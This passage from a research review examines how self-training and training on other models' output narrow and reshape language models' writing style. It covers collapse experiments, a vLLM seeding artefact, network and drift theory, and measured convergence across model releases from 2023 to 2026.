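Liu's main claim is that deeper features decline faster. To test it, Liu ranked the features by depth and by rate of decline and measured how well the rankings matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Across all five models, the correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54, compared with 0.23 between a feature's initial frequency and its rate of decline. The correlation with depth was 0.37 in GPT-2, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), and ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 in the other four models.

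The GPT-2 result was also unstable. Liu ran three more six-generation experiments with different random numbers, and their correlations were only 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 in the main run after six generations.

As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on 3,000 new human-written texts per generation instead of its own output. The correlation with depth was 0.04, and no feature changed by more than about 5% per generation on average. In the self-training run, the use of exclamation marks had fallen by 83% by generation 2. The control is good evidence that self-training caused the large changes in GPT-2's style, but weaker evidence that depth explains them, because the correlations in the three shorter runs were not much higher.

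Deep structures also survived in some of the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, features at depth 2 declined by only 3% on average and subjunctives rose by 4%, while features at depth 0 rose by 345%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common. The tendency for shallow features to gain more than deep ones carried over from GPT-2, but the disappearance of deep features did not.

Exclamation marks are the clearest exception, because they have a depth of 0 and almost vanished from GPT-2's text. Liu argues that they started out too rare to spread, at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, but hedges started out almost as rare, at 1.16, and grew by 44%. A change of genre seems a simpler explanation. All 32 prompts were the openings of plain statements, and the output drifted toward essays, which tend to have few exclamations or questions and many words like *however*. Leaving out exclamation marks and question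 marks raised the overall correlation slightly, to 0.57, so they don't account for the general pattern.

Measured against human annotations, the software that counted the features missed about 30% of instances on average, and about 22% of its detections were wrong. It missed more than two-thirds of passives because it recognized only those with regular verbs. However, its accuracy hardly changed between the first and last generations, so these errors probably made the pattern less clear rather than creating it.

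An experiment with larger models suggests that frequency matters more than Liu found. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that ran the 2023 study.) Each of ten generations wrote 50,000 passages, and each new model started from the original base model. The researchers repeated every condition five times.

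The experiment covered 50 grammatical constructions. In LLaMA-2, the diversity of the rarest quarter fell by 68% and that of the most common quarter by 12%. More common constructions also survived for more generations (correlation 0.73). Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who called," lasted 4.2 generations on average. Purely grammatical ones, such as a simple subject, verb and object, lasted 8.7. The context-dependent constructions were also among the rarest, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of grammatical function.

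Irregular verbs declined in both studies, by 52% in Liu's GPT-2 run and by 43% in the experiment with larger models. In the larger models, *wringed* had replaced *wrung* by the third generation, while *went* largely survived. German verb forms and Turkish word endings also became more regular. Dialect research predicts this kind of simplification, and rare verbs changed first, which suggests that drift contributed.

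Filtering had opposite effects in two of these experiments, evidently because the filters selected for different qualities. Guo, Wu and Yiu kept the 70% of passages that another model rated best on tasks such as answering questions from them, and irregular verbs declined by only 15%. The 2023 study discarded the 20% of texts that a grammar checker rated lowest, and variety fell faster.

### A sampling error that looks like collapse

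Some of the rapid collapse in published experiments may come from the software that generates the text. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such problem to the way researchers use vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and outputs the token with the highest result. Researchers can reproduce these random numbers by reusing the same starting value, called a seed.

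If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers at each position. A token assigned a very small number then appears at that position in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same small number and is chosen even more often.

Liu and Han tested each part of this explanation with StableLM-2-1.6B, restarting from the base model in every generation. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct:

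| Same random numbers for every text | Same random numbers in every generation | Start → generation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% → 15% |
| Yes | No | 98% → 96% |
| No | Yes | 99.9% → 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% → 99.9% |

The rapid loss occurred only when the random numbers were both shared and reused. In seven models, the same error reduced the share to between 4.5% and 38%, but the share stayed at 98% or higher when each text had its own seed. When only 30% of the texts used the repeated seed, the phrase "La County Public Access" appeared in 43% of those texts by the third generation and in none of the others.

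Correcting the seeds did not stop all change. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied drifted slowly, as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of Granite-3.3-2B's texts contained long runs of symbols, but its diversity score remained near the maximum because no two texts were alike.

Liu and Han also found signs of this error in data that Joshua Kazdan and colleagues released from a 2025 study of Gemma-2-27B. In one generation's training set, three-quarters of the entries were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much this affected the study's conclusions. The error can't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random numbers.

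### Restarting from the base model or inheriting weights

Each generation starts from the same base model in some of these experiments and from the previous generation's weights in others. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods using OPT-125M and 1,000 short passages of software documentation. In each of 50 generations, the model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained only on the continuations. Each passage had its own seed, which caused no rapid loss in Liu and Han's tests.

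The researchers measured variety of meaning with the log-determinant described earlier, which falls when answers stop varying in some direction:

| Generation | Change when restarting from the base model | Change when inheriting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

With restarts, the loss leveled off after about five generations. By the end, the typical *λ*, which reflects how far the answers spread in one direction, had shrunk by about a third. With inherited weights, it shrank by about 98%, but with large swings along the way, such as a temporary recovery around generation 35. The leveling off with restarts fits the theory of iterated learning, in which learners with the same initial biases settle into a stable pattern.

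Restarting preserved much more variety of meaning than inheriting weights, but only slightly more variety of wording. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 73% to 33% with restarts and from 72% to 25% with inherited weights.

Liu and Han found no difference between the two methods with StableLM-2-1.6B, but they followed the model for only five generations. The methods also had similar effects in OPT-125M over that span, so this doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues' result. The evidence for a larger gap at later generations comes from one run of each method with one very small model.

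### How these experiments differ from commercial training

In most of these experiments, the models trained on little or no new human text. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, came closer to ordinary practice by keeping all earlier text and adding both human and synthetic posts in each of 20 generations. Each generation started from one of four small base models, chosen at random. When the human posts were general tweets and only a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic, the quality of the output and its variety of meaning hardly changed. Both declined more as the synthetic share rose to about half, but no further beyond that.

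The amount lost also depended on the source of the text. Tweets by US senators and one collection of Reddit posts lost little variety or quality, while another Reddit collection lost much more. When the researchers trained models on several sources at once, the properties of one source had little effect on what the models wrote in the style of another. A result from Wikipedia articles may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will write stories or social media posts.

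Commercial training also uses far more data. The human stories in the 2023 study, one of the larger datasets in these experiments, contained about 100 million tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on trillions. Losses caused by chance may therefore not occur in a commercial model, but the effects of low temperatures, beam search and filters are more likely to.

The experiments show that self-training can narrow and reshape a model's writing, but they are not evidence that developers train models this way. Developers add new data between releases and post-train their models extensively, whereas these experiments retrained base models without the rewards used to shape a finished assistant.

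Self-training also does not necessarily push separate models toward the same style. Liu's five models were never trained on each other's text, and some features of their writing changed in opposite directions. For example, parentheses became 57% less common in GPT-2's writing and 723% more common in Pythia-1.4B's.

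## Theory and experiments with several models trained on one another

When models train on one another's output, one model's habits can spread to the others. How alike they become depends on how much text they exchange and how much human text each developer adds. Researchers have studied such exchanges with mathematics and small experiments, but hardly any have measured style.

### How exchange narrows the gap between models

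Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat each model as a point in a network. Synthetic data flows between models along weighted links. If 30% of model A's synthetic training data comes from model B, the link from B to A has a weight of 0.3. A model can also have a link to itself, since a developer may reuse the model's own earlier output. The weights of all links into a model add up to 1.

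Each model also keeps a fixed supply of human data. *λ* is the weight of synthetic data relative to human data in training, so synthetic data makes up half of the total at *λ* = 1 and 90% at *λ* = 9.

A model that fits its training mixture exactly will match the mixture's averages. For example, let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the share of answers with bulleted lists in model *i*'s human data, and *f<sub>i</sub>* the share in its output. Once the network has settled,

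$$f_i=\frac{h_i+\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}f_j}{1+\lambda}$$

where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the link from model *j* to model *i*.

Suppose lists appear in 80% of model A's human data and 20% of model B's, and *λ* is 1. If both models draw their synthetic data equally from A and B, lists appear in 50% of that data. Model A ends up using lists in 65% of its answers, halfway between 80% and 50%, and model B in 35%. The gap between them halves from 60 percentage points to 30, and shrinks no further because each model keeps training on its own human data.

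Wei and colleagues measure between-model diversity by taking each model's average output and finding its squared distance from the average of all the models. They proved a limit on this diversity for networks in which every link is equally strong in both directions and every model fits its training mixture exactly:

$$D_{\text{final}}\le\frac{D_{\text{human}}}{(1+\lambda\mu)^2}$$

*D*<sub>human</sub> is the diversity of the models' human data, measured the same way. The number *μ* measures how well connected the network is. It is 0 if the network contains groups that exchange nothing with each other, and 1 if every model draws equally on the output of all models, including its own.

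With equal sharing and *λ* = 1, the models keep at most a quarter of the diversity in their human data. This matches the example, where halving the gap reduced its square to a quarter.

Weak links between groups preserve much more of the difference between them. Suppose the network consists of two equal groups, and the models in each group take 5% of their synthetic data from the other group and the rest equally from their own. Then *μ* is 0.1, and the limit for differences between the groups rises to about 83%. Differences within each group still shrink to a quarter, a pattern like that of the Norwegian towns Odda and Tyssedal.

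The share of synthetic data matters as much as the links. If the share is 10%, the limit is 81% with equal sharing and 98% with two weakly linked groups. At 90%, the limits fall to 1% and 28%.

A fall in between-model diversity doesn't always mean that variety has disappeared. The next table applies the earlier formula for splitting diversity to models A and B, with *λ* = 1 throughout:

| Source of synthetic data | A's use of lists | B's use of lists | Diversity within models | Diversity between models | Total |
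|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.500 |
| 95% own output, 5% the other model's | 77% | 23% | 0.351 | 0.149 | 0.500 |
| Both models equally | 65% | 35% | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.500 |
| Model A only | 80% | 50% | 0.410 | 0.045 | 0.455 |

When the two models share their outputs equally, each becomes more varied as they become more alike, and total diversity stays the same. A user of model B sees more lists than before, even though the two models now differ less. When both train on model A's output, as they might if A were the most popular model, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but only B's style changes, and total diversity falls.

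The limit is less informative for networks with one-way or unequal links, which are probably closer to reality. The general version that Wei and colleagues proved never falls below twice the diversity of the human data, so it can't show that exchange reduces diversity in such a network. The limit also depends on the diversity of the human data, and developers who all rely on Common Crawl and Wikipedia start with fewer differences to lose.

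The calculation also assumes that repeated training reaches a stable state. It won't if an error in one model passes through its output to other models and comes back larger each time. But exchange between models can also reduce this risk. Wei and colleagues analyzed a simple system of four models, one of which exaggerates its own habits by a factor of 1.8. When each model trained only on its own output and human data, the system became unstable once synthetic data made up more than about 56% of training data. Linking the models raised that threshold to more than 82%, because the steadier models diluted the exaggeration.

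### Tests with image models

To see whether these effects appear in real neural networks, Wei and colleagues retrained four image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One generator had real data from all ten classes, while the others had only two or three classes each, such as cats and deer. In each round, every generator produced 10,000 images and then trained on a mixture of real and generated ones. The researchers used another neural network to turn the images into vectors and compared the average vector for each generator.

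Generators trained on one another's outputs mostly became more alike as the share of synthetic data in their training rose. In a ring arrangement, stronger links between the generators made their differences disappear faster.

Isolated generators, by contrast, did not become more alike with more synthetic data, because each one deteriorated in its own way. The same thing happened in a simpler test, in which small models learned to produce points clustered around eight centers on a circle. With a large synthetic share, isolated models could even grow further apart, and the results varied widely over three runs. Linking the models did not always prevent divergence, because errors from one unstable model could spread around a loop and raise the diversity score of the whole network.

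Unstable models can look diverse, as incoherent small language models did in Davey and colleagues' comparison. Researchers studying language models trained on one another's output would need to check the quality of the writing as well as its variety, or they might mistake a model's breakdown for a range of styles.

### What population genetics adds

The network calculation follows averages and leaves out chance. The Wright–Fisher model of drift, from population genetics, includes it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats each model as a collection of items, such as facts, abilities or habits, that the model produces with different probabilities. A child model learns from a finite sample of its parent's output, so it loses rare items by drift.

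Human data has the role of immigration, which brings lost variants back into a population. Suppose each generation trains on a sample of its parent's output plus *m* new human examples, and discards all earlier data. If the human examples are a small minority, the chance that two items drawn from a model differ eventually settles at about

$$D=D_{\text{human}}\cdot\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

One human example per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity in human data, and ten preserve 95%. The amount of synthetic data does not appear in the formula, so Gilestro concludes that what matters is the number of human examples, not their share of the training data.

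This rule describes the very long run. Larger samples drift more slowly, so a lineage trained on two million synthetic examples and ten human ones would take roughly 100,000 generations to approach the 95% level. The measure is also insensitive to rare items, which a small batch of human examples will usually miss. The share of human data did matter in Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, but they kept all earlier data and studied how accurate the estimates were, not whether variety survived.

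The formula comes from a standard model of many island populations that all receive migrants from the same mainland. In that model, the diversity missing from each island remains as differences between islands. For many separate lineages of language models, this implies that without human data, each lineage would eventually settle on one item, and all the variety would lie between lineages. With one human example per generation, one-third of the variety would lie between lineages and the rest within them. With ten, only about 5% would lie between lineages.

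Training on a shared supply of human text can thus make models more alike while keeping each model's output varied. Differences between models are not always worth preserving, since some may exist only because the models happened to lose different features of human text.

Exchanging synthetic text can also restore what one model has lost, because another may have kept it. But Gilestro proved that mixing several parents' outputs does little for the rarest items. Suppose only one of four models still produces an item, once in 100,000 examples, and a new model trains on 10,000 examples. If all the examples come from one parent chosen at random, the item has about a 2.4% chance of appearing among them, because there is only a one-in-four chance of choosing the right parent. If they come equally from all four, the right parent supplies only 2,500 examples, and the chance is about 2.5%.

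The mixture helps more common items considerably. If the same parent produced the item once in 1,000 examples, the chance would be 25% with one random parent and 92% with the mixture. In a training set of billions of sentences, even quite unusual phrases would count as common in this sense.

A trait that survives in the mixture may still disappear if developers sample at a low temperature. Suppose one of four models always begins its answers with an anecdote and the others never do. Pooling their output equally makes anecdotes 25% of all openings. If every model learns that proportion and samples at a temperature of 0.5, with only one alternative opening, the share falls to 10% in the next round and about 1% in the one after. Trained only on its own output, the first model would have kept using anecdotes. Training on the pooled output makes its usual opening a minority form, and low-temperature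 sampling then nearly eliminates it, much as dialect leveling removes minority forms.

The network limit and the immigration formula both leave out this combination of exchange and selection, which is the process most likely to give large models a common style.

Gilestro also trained neural networks to see how closely they followed the theory. Networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than expected from drift alone, because they still gave some probability to items missing from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster. Most of the experiments with several language models combined their weights instead of exchanging text. In one, three lineages that averaged their weights every generation fell from 65% to 27% accuracy on six tasks. This result may not apply to models that exchange text, because averaging two models' weights can damage abilities that both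 had.

### Experiments with language models

Vu and colleagues retrained several language models on one another's output. Each developer starts with public human data that all developers use and private human data that only it has. In later generations, the developers reuse both and add new text produced by all the models. One setting controls the balance of public and private data, and another the share of synthetic text.

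The main experiment used three copies of the small model OPT-350m. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on science questions, another on grade-school mathematics and the third on grade-school science, and used a collection of books as the public data. They then retrained all three for 15 generations on 12,500 examples at a time. Each model produced its synthetic text by completing prompts from its own private dataset.

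The researchers tested every model on all three subjects using loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token. When the models exchanged no text, they did worse on one another's subjects. In one example, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's questions, compared with about 2 for the model that had trained on them. When the models exchanged text, they improved on one another's subjects and their performance converged. The first model's loss in the example also fell to about 2.

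This is good evidence that models can pass on knowledge through their output, but much weaker evidence of a common style, because two models can predict the same answers equally well and still write differently. All three models also began as copies of one base model, so they were already more alike than models from different companies.

The benefits of convergence in Vu and colleagues' mathematical analysis may not extend to style, because the analysis assumes that all the developers are estimating the same true relationship. Each developer's data may reveal only part of that relationship, and training on one another's outputs can fill in the missing parts, so under suitable conditions every model's average estimate approaches the truth. In a simulation, a small or moderate share of synthetic data made every model more accurate, with larger gains when the developers' data differed more.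 With synthetic data alone, errors keep accumulating. It is good for all models to reach the one correct answer to an arithmetic question, but there is no correct way to begin an essay, so if they all come to begin one the same way, readers lose variety and gain nothing in accuracy.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether it is better to train one model on all the available text or divide it among several. They split about 800,000 tokens from Wikipedia among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2. Each copy trained on its own portion and wrote continuations of passages from that portion. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored each group by its models' average perplexity on other human-written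 Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best with both kinds of model. Groups of 16 started badly, since each model had trained on only a sixteenth of the human text, but they improved over time. When the researchers ran OPT-125M for 20 rounds, the best group size continued to rise. With versions of the models almost three times as large, groups of 16 already did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with human text in each round helped single models most, but had little effect on which group size did best.

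Dividing a fixed amount of text among more models leaves each with less to train on, and less training on poor synthetic text could itself slow the decline. Hodel and West therefore ran further tests. A single model trained on smaller amounts of its own output declined about as much as before. Two copies trained on the same full dataset also declined, while one OPT-125M paired with one GPT-2 did better than two of either. These tests suggest that differences between the models account for at least part of the benefit.

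Their explanation is that text helps a model only if it is closer to human writing than what the model already produces. A model's own output rarely meets that condition, but another model's output is more likely to, because it may contain something the first model has forgotten or never learned.

The experiment measured diversity by the number of models in the group, which would still be 16 if all 16 had become identical, so it did not test whether the models stayed different from one another. After the first round, the models drew equally on one pool of synthetic text and, in the main experiment, trained on no further human text. According to the network theory, that arrangement leaves no lasting differences between models. The human-written passages used as prompts or each model's earlier training might have preserved some.

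Hodel and West plotted how well the models in each group predicted individual passages of human text. In every group, the scores were less spread out in the last round than in the first. But this spread combines differences between passages with differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much the models converged.

A study with much larger models also found a benefit from mixing sources, though it involved only one round of training. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on answers to a varied set of questions. The answers came from people, from a single Llama model or from four developers' models. Models fine-tuned on the four-source answers predicted human answers better and kept a more varied vocabulary than those fine-tuned on the single Llama model's answers.

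Even with four sources, the answers were still far from human variety. The researchers measured how well the original Llama model predicted the fine-tuned models' answers, where higher perplexity means an answer is less typical of Llama. For the smaller model, average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after training on four, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four sources closed less than a tenth of the gap between single-source and human training.

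The comparison also doesn't isolate the number of sources, because the single source was always a Llama model. The single-source models therefore learned from text much like their own, while the others also learned from unrelated models. Part of the benefit may have come from having any unfamiliar source rather than from having four sources.

### Why exchange can help each model and still make them alike

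If model A has lost an idiom that model B still uses, and B has lost one that A still uses, training on each other's text may leave both models with both idioms. Each model would then have a larger repertoire, but the two would differ less. The slower decline that Hodel and West measured is therefore compatible with the convergence that Wei and colleagues derived and that Vu and colleagues observed in their models' performance.

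The protection also weakens as the models converge. If each of *N* models has kept an item with probability *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their losses, Gilestro gives the chance that at least one of them still has it as

$$\rho q+(1-\rho)\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

If four models have each kept an idiom with a probability of 30%, the chance that at least one of them still has it is 76% when their losses are independent. The chance falls to 53% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% if the models always lose the same idioms. In that last case, training a model on the other models' text preserves idioms no better than training it on its own.

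Exchanging outputs also can't restore anything that all the models have lost. Sampling and post-training methods that developers share are likely to cause such losses, because they push every model in the same direction. New human text can restore the missing forms, and using different human text for each developer's models can also keep the models distinct. Experiments have not yet shown how much of either is needed in practice.

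### The missing experiment on style

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It used three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose developers are in different countries. The researchers started a shared pool with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. At each step, each model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin, one of which was added to the pool. After 60 steps, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts.

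The researchers turned each model's answers into vectors and averaged them. Their overall measure of the distance between the three models fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's 40 answers also became nearly identical to one another, whereas in the idealized case of equal sharing, exchange makes each model more varied.

However, the models only read posts from the pool before answering and never trained on it, so the experiment shows how models respond to text in their prompts, not what they learn permanently. It also had no comparison in which each model read only its own earlier posts, so it cannot show how much of the convergence came from reading other models' posts.

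The growing pool may also have contributed. At the start, each model read its own random selection of ten posts and based all 40 answers on it. By the end, each read about 100 posts, so the three selections were much more similar, which alone would have made the answers more alike.

Wang and colleagues asked for exactly one sentence because they wanted to compare meaning rather than linguistic structure. They left measures such as the depth of sentence trees for future work. One-sentence answers to a single prompt also left no room for differences in headings, lists or the order of ideas.

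No published study appears to have measured style directly in a large-scale experiment with several models. Such an experiment would retrain models from several developers over many generations, with some groups exchanging text and others receiving the same amount of synthetic text from their own lineages. The existing repeated retraining experiments used language models of at most about 355 million parameters and measured how well they predicted human text. Schaffelder and Gatt used models of up to 70 billion parameters and measured vocabulary, but stopped after one round and did not test whether separately trained models became alike.

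## Trends across released models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can give older and newer released models the same prompts and compare the answers, but they can't control how companies train the models. Since 2023, answers from different companies' models have become more similar in general meaning but, in many ways, more different in wording and presentation. The largest companies' models remain easy to recognize.

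### Average distance between companies' models

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, by Nirav Patel and three colleagues at Duke University, tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered two sets of prompts. The first was based on the Alternate Uses Task, a standard psychological test of creativity that asks for original uses of a common object such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers used ten objects. The second set was 100 real chatbot requests from Infinity-Chat, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues collected.

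Each model answered each prompt once. The researchers divided the 27 months in which the models came out into nine consecutive three-month periods. They measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, comparing only models from different providers released in the same period, and fitted a straight line to the distances across the periods.

| Prompts | Average distance, first period | Average distance, last period | Change per period |
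|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Infinity-Chat | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

The distance fell by more than a fifth on the Alternate Uses Task but only by about 5% on Infinity-Chat, mostly from 2025 on. Because some providers had released many more models than others, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time randomly choosing one model per provider in each period. The distance fell every time, so the result doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. It could still depend on the prompts or the embedding, and it depends heavily on the earliest periods, which contain the fewest models.

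The researchers collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they couldn't separate variety within models from variety between them. Suppose two models each output *oak* 60% of the time and *maple* 40%. If each answers once, their answers will differ 48% of the time. If both later output *oak* 90% of the time and *maple* 10%, their answers will differ only 18% of the time. The measured distance between the models falls, although they were alike from the start and only the variety within each one has shrunk.

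Longer answers could also lower the distance. The researchers treated each list of uses as a single text. If newer models list more uses, two lists will share more of the obvious ones, even if no single idea has become more popular. Newer models tend to write more. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared essays by six models from a 2024 dataset with essays that six other, mostly newer models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. On one topic, the average length rose from about 560 to 900 words.

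The small embedding model that Patel and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also cuts off text after the first 256 tokens by default, so distances between long answers may mostly reflect their openings. The researchers list response length among the factors that future work should rule out. The larger decline came from the test in which a change in length would probably matter most, so neither figure measures only how much the models' ideas have converged.

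### Closer in meaning, further apart in wording

A study with a different embedding and repeated answers supports part of this result. Qiu and colleagues compared one model per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five families whose weights anyone can download: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. They collected at least 30 usable answers per model to each of 279 prompts. By their embedding measure, the distance between families fell by 10%, which agrees with the Duke study. Other measures moved in different directions:

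| Feature | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| General meaning, by embedding | −10% |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Density of paragraphs | −22% |
| Length of answers | +32% |
| How common the words are | +33% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78% |
| Type of opening | +85% |
| Type of closing | +169% |

The newer models' answers were more alike in overall theme and in when they used lists, but less alike in their specific points and in how they began and ended. The two studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things.

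Each model became more repetitive. Differences between answers from the same model shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. For example, the typical difference in how common the words were fell from 0.097 to 0.080 for answers from the same model, but rose from 0.138 to 0.183 for answers from different models.

Five models per year form only ten pairs, and each family belongs to four of them, so a single company could raise the average distance considerably by adopting a new way of ending answers. The significance tests accounted for variation in the choice of prompts but not of models. Percentages can also exaggerate changes in features on which the models hardly differed at first. Qiu and colleagues note that the models' sizes and designs also changed between years, and they do not attribute the trends to a cause.

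Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* that newer models use less varied grammar. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. Software based on a detailed, hand-built grammar of English then identified the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical class of each word. These classes are narrow; one might contain only verbs that require two particular kinds of complement.

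The newspaper's writing hardly changed between late 2023 and early 2025. But newer models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, used less varied constructions than models from 2023, and much less varied word classes. The 2023 models had used more varied word classes than the newspaper. The researchers found that the newer models tended to avoid specifics such as names, dates and measurements, which left fewer occasions for certain constructions.

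However, the older models were all base models, while the newer ones were assistants and received different prompts. The comparison can't show whether post-training, the prompts or something else that changed between the two dates caused the loss.

### One-word answers across releases

Parikh's One-Word Census avoids the problems of length and embeddings. The 105 models in its October 2026 version come from more than 20 developers and range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers. For example, 99% of the answers for a desert were *Sahara*, and 96% of those for a mountain were *Everest*. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The models agreed least about virtues, where the most common answer, *honesty*, made up 23%.

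This uniformity was greater among the 87 models from major and enterprise developers, where one answer reached 80% in 31 categories. Among the other 18, which were mostly small or adapted by hobbyists, one answer reached 80% in only 15 categories.

Parikh compared the release order of 58 models in six lineages with their surprisal, which measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of all the others. The correlation was −0.27 (*p* = 0.042), so later releases tended to give more conventional answers. But some lineages switch between large and small models. Google's, for instance, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to several of the cheaper Flash models. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.42).

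| Lineage | Surprisal in bits | Correlation with release order within a tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) to 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) to 1.13 (3.6 Flash) | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) to 1.17 (4.5), then level | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) to between 1.20 and 1.57 (later models) | −0.70 (flagships) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5), then 1.19 to 1.98 (generation 5) | +0.40 (flagships) |
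| DeepSeek | Up and down between 1.61 and 3.23 | Not reported |

Four of the six lineages became more conformist, and Claude did too until its fifth generation reversed the trend. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave clearly less conventional answers than Opus 4.5, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to its level. Excluding Claude makes the correlation within tiers −0.40 and statistically significant, but Parikh chose this analysis after seeing the results and treats it as exploratory. The census therefore doesn't support a general rule that each new release is more conventional than the last.

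Surprisal depends on the other models in the comparison, so newer models might look conventional simply because the census contains so many of them. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against equal numbers of models from three periods. The ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.986).

The changes were also moderate. In categories with a dominant answer, the newest model in each lineage averaged 0.48 bits and the oldest 1.04, so other models typically gave the newest models' answers about one and a half times as often as the oldest models' answers. In categories without a clear favorite, the newest averaged 2.51 bits and the oldest 2.90.

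DeepSeek's score changed far more between two versions built on the same base model, rising from 1.61 bits for V3-0324 to 3.23 for V3.2, which DeepSeek had trained further. The earlier version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and the later one did so in only 7. Part of the difference came from more varied sampling, since the gap shrank to about half a bit when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. Still, training after the base model evidently changed DeepSeek's score by more than the GPT lineage's score had changed since GPT-3.5.

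### Shared second choices and family resemblances

Models that avoid the most common answer usually give the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than *ketchup*, it was *mustard* 91% of the time. *Tesla* made up 95% of the inventors named other than *Edison*, and *broccoli* 83% of the vegetables other than *carrot*. Claude Fable 5 consistently chose *mango* as a fruit, but this is less independent than it looks, because *mango* made up 77% of all the models' answers other than *apple*. Counting how often models avoid the most common answer therefore overstates their variety.

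The shared second choices also make it hard to tell whether two models are related. Any two models that often avoid *ketchup* will often agree on *mustard*, whether or not they are related. Parikh therefore classed each answer as the most common in its category, the second or third most common, or rarer. Simulations then redrew each model's words but kept its number of answers in each class. None of the 5,460 pairs of models agreed significantly more often than expected from the simulations, but 96 categories contain too few rare answers to reveal much about a single pair.

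When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, related models shared more uncommon answers than unrelated ones did. The difference was 6.01 points on a scale that gave rarer answers more weight, compared with 2.66 in the simulations. The closest match was a relative for 56 of the 93 models that had one in the census, compared with about 43 in the simulations. Each family therefore has some habits of its own, despite the common preference for *oak* and *ketchup*. Developers could pass these habits on by reusing training data, building on earlier weights or training new models on their predecessors' text, but the census can't distinguish between these routes.

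### Comparisons with people

The models' answers were more concentrated than American students' in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data. The two exceptions were countries, where students favored their own, and occupations, where 33% of students and 32% of model answers named a doctor. In the 14 categories where the answers themselves could be compared, counting one vote per model, 92% of the votes named something that at least one student had also named.

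The models rarely gave some of the students' common second choices. 14% of students named *orange* as their first fruit, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. *Tomato* made up 11% of the students' vegetables and 0.2% of the models', although models may leave it out because botanists classify it as a fruit. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers than the students.

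Davey and colleagues extended the comparison between models and people beyond English, using longer answers in 13 languages. Their 23 models came from five open-weight families: OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. The result held for 245 of the 253 pairs of models. Each of the other eight pairs included one of two very small models whose text often became incoherent outside English.

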